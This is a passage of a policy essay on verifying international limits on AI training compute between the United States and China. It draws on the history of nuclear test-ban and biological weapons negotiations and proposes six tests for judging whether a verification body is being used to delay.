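A formula would reverse that incentive. The agreement could cut the threshold to a third of its level each year unless the council agreed otherwise, so a deadlock would leave the cut in place and companies could plan ahead. But the formula could be wrong. After three years it would have divided the threshold by 27. If the compute needed for a given capability had actually fallen tenfold each year, the limit would be 37 times too high. If it had fallen by a factor of only 1.8 each year, the limit would be between four and five times too strict, and companies would lose useful models for no gain in safety. No formula could account in advance for a sudden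 invention like the transformer. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller clusters as the limit fell.

The best arrangement is probably a formula with two corrections. The staff would publish a new estimate of the rate every few months and could adjust the threshold within a narrow band, for example by up to half. Larger changes would need the council's approval. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Its expert panels assess the science regularly, and if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the limits for every party. Two countries alone cannot form such a majority when they disagree, which is another reason to prefer a formula that works without a vote.

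### Experts whom both sides trust

All these schemes give power to technical staff, and most people who understand the largest training runs work for American or Chinese companies. Each government will suspect the other's nationals of spying or biasing their findings. MIRI's draft lets both the accuser and the accused reject members of a challenge inspection team. This keeps obviously hostile inspectors off the team, but it also lets a government reject the people most likely to catch its violations.

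The Brazilian and Argentine agency, by contrast, borrows inspectors from both governments and sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, so the inspectors don't need to be neutral. An AI body could similarly have an American and a Chinese team analyze the same records independently, and a third team from other countries explain any difference. If all three agreed on the FLOP count, neither government could easily dismiss it. Qualified analysts exist outside the two countries, for example at the UK AI Security Institute, though Beijing might not regard a close American ally as neutral.

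Experts could also earn trust through a record of correct judgments. The organisers of the joint experiments described earlier could test candidates on data from clusters with and without hidden training runs, and publish how often each candidate was right. Both governments could then consider an expert's accuracy as well as their nationality.

To avoid conflicts of interest, inspectors would have to sell their shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before joining one they had inspected, and the body would have to pay them enough to accept these restrictions. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could refuse the Director-General a second term, so a Director-General who wanted to stay would have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed either government. Limiting the Director-General to a single term of six or seven years would remove that reason.

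## Can a body avoid becoming a way to delay?

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve, so a party that benefits from the old threshold can gain by prolonging talks. Critics from opposite camps suspect that a verification body, or the years of talks before one, would give somebody an excuse for delay, but they disagree about who would be stalling and who would lose.

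### Three complaints

The most common complaint in Washington is that China would use talks or limits to catch up. McGuire writes that Beijing treats AI safety talks as a way to obtain "technology that China needs to catch up". The R Street Institute, like Dodge and Hochberg, worries more about limits. Dodge and Hochberg expect limits to slow "everyone else down, while China tries to speed up".

Talks with China have not slowed the United States so far. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said after the trip that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Limits could slow the United States, but they do not always help the country that is behind. In April 1958 a panel of American scientists concluded that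 continued nuclear testing by both superpowers would quickly erode the US lead, so a test ban would help preserve it. A freeze on AI chips would protect the American lead in the same way.

The opposite complaint is that a leading state or company calls verification unready to avoid restraining itself. Soviet officials repeatedly made this complaint during the early talks on a nuclear test ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that Khrushchev at first refused a meeting of experts because he considered a ban a political rather than a scientific matter. In 1961 his negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States of dragging out the talks so that France could take over weapons research for NATO.

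Some American politicians are similarly impatient about AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and says "it can't wait until 2027", VOA reported. Her timetable leaves no time for a long research programme on verification. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause lets the company keep training until outsiders can verify a pause, which gives it a commercial reason not to hurry. Its defenders can point out that the verification tools are immature. A company could answer the suspicion that it is stalling by lending chips and engineers to the people building those tools.

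A third group fears that a body would survive for decades with no power to act. In 2012 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, told the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, that it was no longer living up to expectations. Supporters reply that a weak body can preserve skills governments will need later. The test-ban organisation, for instance, detects explosions even though it still has no right to inspect. But a weak body also lets governments claim to be acting when they are not.

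### The Geneva experts of 1958

On 1 July 1958, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main difficulty because, from far away, an explosion looks much like an earthquake. The Soviet delegation thought the existing earthquake stations were good enough, while two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650. By 21 August the scientists had accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships. They expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion.

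A day later, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop American testing for a year once negotiations began, if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. He would renew the halt each year if the inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. All three nuclear powers rushed through tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and then stopped testing.

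The scientists' agreement, which they had based on data from a single underground nuclear explosion, broke down within five months. In January 1959 the Americans presented results from new tests in Nevada suggesting that the network could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. An American physicist then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its signal up to 300-fold. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat.

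Most of this alarm proved excessive. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that there were almost no such confusing earthquakes. The cavity was also harder to build than critics had assumed. American engineers expected a small one to cost $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig. But the Americans who raised these doubts in 1959 had very little data, so their mistakes are not proof of bad faith.

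The conference had also avoided two questions that later caused trouble. It did not discuss deliberate cheating or settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted each member to have a veto over inspections.

The halt in nuclear testing is the best historical evidence that a rival can use talks to catch up. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began its largest series of tests up to then, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. The United States government had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. The United States carried out a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet series began, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until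 April 1962.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1961 the argument had shifted to how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. The United States wanted 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban Missile Crisis the Americans came down to between eight and ten, then to seven, while Khrushchev stayed at two or three.

Seismologists had grounds for doubt. When the United States set off a bomb 350 metres under New Mexico in December 1961, calculations from the tremors put it about 130 kilometres down. The Soviet Union's proposed criteria would have required inspectors to treat it as an earthquake. Yet Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the planned network. They estimate that the network would have performed about ten times better than that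 standard.

The missing technology was therefore only a few years away, but having it sooner might not have produced a treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

Both governments also passed up chances to agree to limits they could already check. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed to ban only tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Khrushchev refused because underground tests would continue, but accepted much the same bargain four years later. In the meantime, countries carried out more nuclear tests in 1962 than in any other year. The United States also proposed, in February 1960, to ban underground tests that caused tremors above an agreed strength, and to lower that limit as joint research improved detection. The Soviet Union accepted the limit the following month, but the two sides still disagreed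 about inspections and smaller tests.

The partial test ban of 1963 ended most fallout, which had been the main public grievance, but the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### Twenty years of seismology

The Group of Scientific Experts began work under a decision of 22 July 1976, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Its task was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, and it had no authority to negotiate a nuclear test ban. For most of its existence, no such negotiations took place. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain abandoned their talks in 1980, and countries carried out around 700 nuclear tests between the group's founding and the end of 1992.

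During those years the group was building and testing a working system, though a critic could fairly have called the group a substitute for a decision. Research institutes in many countries supplied stations and staff, and the group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991. *GSETT 3* (1994), the plan for a third trial, described an "operationally realistic" test of how fast the system could collect data. That trial began in January 1995, and its stations and data centre became the starting point for the treaty's own network.

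The decision to ban tests came from governments. Russia, France and the United States had halted testing before the conference decided to negotiate, according to *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the negotiations. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a 1996 report by the British disarmament group Acronym, records that 156 states supported the UN General Assembly's call for a treaty in December 1993. It also records that the conference gave its negotiators a working group on verification from the start and told them to take the seismologists' results into account.

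The first chairman of the nuclear test ban talks hoped to finish by spring 1995 and failed. In May 1995 the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to extend it indefinitely, as part of a package that included a promise to complete the test ban by the end of 1996. This deadline had more force because countries without nuclear weapons had given up a bargaining chip in return for it. When India blocked the final text at the Geneva talks, where every member had a veto, Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to three.

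### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and governments tried for a decade to add some. In 1991 its members asked experts to study possible measures, and two years later the experts reported on 21 of them. Negotiations on a protocol started in January 1995 and were meant to finish before a review conference in November 2001. In spring 2001 the chairman of the negotiations produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

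In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no further changes could make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a country determined to cheat and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting was suspended for a year.

The technical objection had merit, because a biological weapons programme can hide in a small ordinary laboratory, but the United States had other reasons to dislike inspections. The New York Times had revealed in September 2001 that American agencies were running secret biodefence projects, which foreign inspectors might have wanted to see. Other governments also disputed parts of the text. Daley, in War on the Rocks, lists disagreements over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and says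 the nature of biotechnology made them harder to resolve.

Several governments had held practice visits at biological plants during the talks, so trials alone are not enough to make a negotiation succeed. The deadline did not help either, because there was no set consequence for missing it. Members returned to annual meetings, and in 2006 they created a support unit with three staff and no power to inspect anything. This is probably the clearest example of the outcome critics fear, in which a body survives but has no power.

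### The fissile material talks

In December 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a nuclear test ban and for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Both were to be negotiated in Geneva. Negotiators finished the test ban in less than three years, but serious negotiations on the second treaty had still not begun more than three decades later.

In March 1995 the conference agreed on a mandate that left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and then lapsed. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations, but Pakistan prevented them from carrying it out. Pakistan objects that a ban on new production alone would make India's advantage in existing stocks permanent. Chinese critics make a similar objection to a freeze on AI chips.

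In 2004 George W. Bush's administration announced that nobody could effectively verify a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and two years later it submitted a draft without international checks. Barack Obama's administration reversed this position in 2009. The equipment for detecting enrichment had changed much less in those five years than the official judgement had. This is a strong reason to ask anyone who says verification isn't ready which measurement would change their mind.

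While diplomats argued over the agenda, the UN convened two more groups of experts, in 2014 and 2017, to discuss what a treaty might contain. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already stopped producing fissile material for weapons. India and Pakistan kept producing it and enlarged their arsenals.

### What made preparation pay off

Seismologists and biological weapons experts both spent years studying verification before any treaty was in sight. Their efforts differed in three ways that were visible at the time. The seismologists ran the system they were recommending and reported how well it worked, while the biological protocol had practice visits but no accepted measure of success. By the early 1990s, three of the five main nuclear testing powers had stopped testing, so a test ban would only confirm what they were already doing. There was also a way to get a test ban past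 a single government that refused to agree, whereas the fissile material talks had no way round a veto.

This history does not show that expert work causes political decisions. The seismic group worked for 17 years before governments were ready to use its results, and if they had never become ready, its work would have gone unused. The test ban is only a partial success, because it has not formally taken effect.

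Delay does much more harm with AI. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set when negotiations began would be about 19 times too loose by the end if they took as long as those on the test ban, and about 1,300 times too loose if they took as long as those on the biological protocol. A seventeen-year wait for a political opening would make any figure in the original plan meaningless.

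### Six tests for a new body

Outsiders can check what negotiators have committed to, but not whether they are sincere. The past cases suggest six things to look for.

An interim limit shows that the parties are giving something up while the talks continue. It should start at a level that existing methods can check, as the American proposal of 1960 would have done. At the rates used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s and nearly 400 megawatts. A government could hardly hide that from satellites, even if it divided the work among ten sites. The parties could lower the limit each time inspectors showed in a trial that they could detect smaller runs. The dangers are that a party prepares to break the limit while observing it, as the Soviet Union did before 1961, or that the first limit becomes permanent because it has relieved the pressure for a stricter one.

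Delays are easier to see when a body has to deliver specific results by set dates. Each deadline has to apply to something that either works or does not, such as an inventory that accounts for 99 per cent of the chips at two named data centres by the following June. Negotiators can satisfy a vaguer promise with a report. Deadlines also fail when the parties set them for show, and if a body misses its first two, everyone stops taking the next one seriously.

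Trial inspections should begin in the first months and include deliberate cheating, which the experts of 1958 left out and had to address a year later. Trials can also become a way to delay, because every good one reveals another weakness. The parties can guard against this by setting the pass mark beforehand, for example by requiring inspectors to find nine of ten hidden training runs. They also need to agree on how new evidence can change the mark. Otherwise one unexpected result could halt the whole process, as the Nevada data nearly did. A host can also offer only the sites that are easiest to inspect, so the inspectors should choose at least some of the trial sites.

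The founding text should set out rights of access. The scientists in Geneva left the question of access to diplomats, who never settled it. A right may still go unused, as happened with challenge inspections for chemical weapons, and a government may agree to generous access because it expects never to ratify the agreement. Starting access provisionally when the parties sign would deal with the ratification problem, but the right could still go unused.

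Published findings let outsiders correct mistakes. After the first contained underground nuclear test, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. Scientists protested, and the commission revised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. An AI body could publish its methods, its error rates and a list of the visits that governments refused, without revealing any company's secrets. But member governments might classify the awkward results and release the rest. Publication can also give the parties something to argue about for years, as the Nevada data did.

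A consequence for missing a deadline is the hardest of the six to design. Under Eisenhower's offer, the halt in testing would end if the inspection system was not ready, so anyone who wanted to resume testing had a reason to obstruct the system. The opposite rule, in which an interim limit tightens after a missed deadline, would reward obstruction by whichever side gains most from a tighter limit. Penalising the party that caused the delay would be fairer. A government that refused a scheduled trial could lose its vote on the next threshold, or its right to see the other side's declarations. Someone would have to rule on who caused the delay, which is easier if the body keeps a public record of refusals. Any party could still escape the penalty by leaving.

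### How the proposals and the dialogue measure up

| Test | MIRI's halt | Certification of regulators | Daley's declarations | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim limit | Strict once in force; none in the first preparatory stages | None between countries | Undeclared large runs banned | None |
| Dated deliverables | Registration within 120 days | None set | None set | A meeting due by November |
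| Early trials | Real inspections once in force | Could audit one willing country | Short rounds of testing | None announced |
| Access in the founding text | Yes, but each power can block it | To regulators more than companies | By request; disputes unresolved | None |
| Published findings | Full results go to two governments | Likely, on the aviation model | Experts publish their uncertainty | None promised |
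| Consequence for delay | None if the council deadlocks | Loss of trade in the strong form | For breaches, not delay | None |

MIRI's agreement would leave the least room for delay once it took effect, because the limit would apply from the start. Delay could come earlier, during the gradual steps MIRI suggests, such as renouncing certain cyberattacks, then opening secure channels, then giving notice of large training runs. These steps have no dates, so a government could take the first two, claim credit for them and stop. MIRI could reduce this risk by adding a high interim limit at the stage when governments begin to report their training runs.

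Certification has the best penalty for failure when it requires every member to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Its weakness is that the organisers could spend years refining standards before anyone has to be certified, and no regulator would lose anything in the meantime. They could begin by publishing an audit of one volunteer, such as a country that wants to buy AI chips, and announcing the date on which trade rules would follow. But if the United States and China stayed outside, the agency might meet every deadline and still not check the largest training runs.

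The declaration design takes the least effort to start, so it is also the easiest to leave unfinished. Daley wants early tests of possible ways to cheat, but sets no date by which they must lead to an agreement. A suitable first step would be for each country to declare one training run, which the joint secretariat would check within 30 days of the run's end. The two governments would learn whether the secretariat could get the records it asked for, and the public would learn whether either government had refused. Declarations alone would not slow anyone down, so a lagging state would have little chance to use them to hold others back while it caught up. It might still learn something from the records, which is McGuire's fear about talks.

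The US-China dialogue meets only the test on dates, and meets it weakly. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The understanding reached in Shenzhen on human control of military AI is no firmer. The governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have not decided which military operations the understanding covers.

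Neither government has described the dialogue as a verification body, so it would be unfair to call it a failed one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The dialogue is not delaying limits, because neither government was about to accept any. It would become a way to delay if officials began to cite it as a reason not to negotiate further, or if each meeting did nothing except schedule the next.

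The two governments could easily show that their incident channel is not a way to delay. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the officials who run the channel and agree to hold an unannounced drill within 90 days, in which each side sends a test alert and the other must answer within an agreed number of hours. They could then publish the response times. A drill would not reveal secrets or limit any training run, so if a government refused even this, it would be hard to believe its claim that immature technology is what prevents stronger measures.
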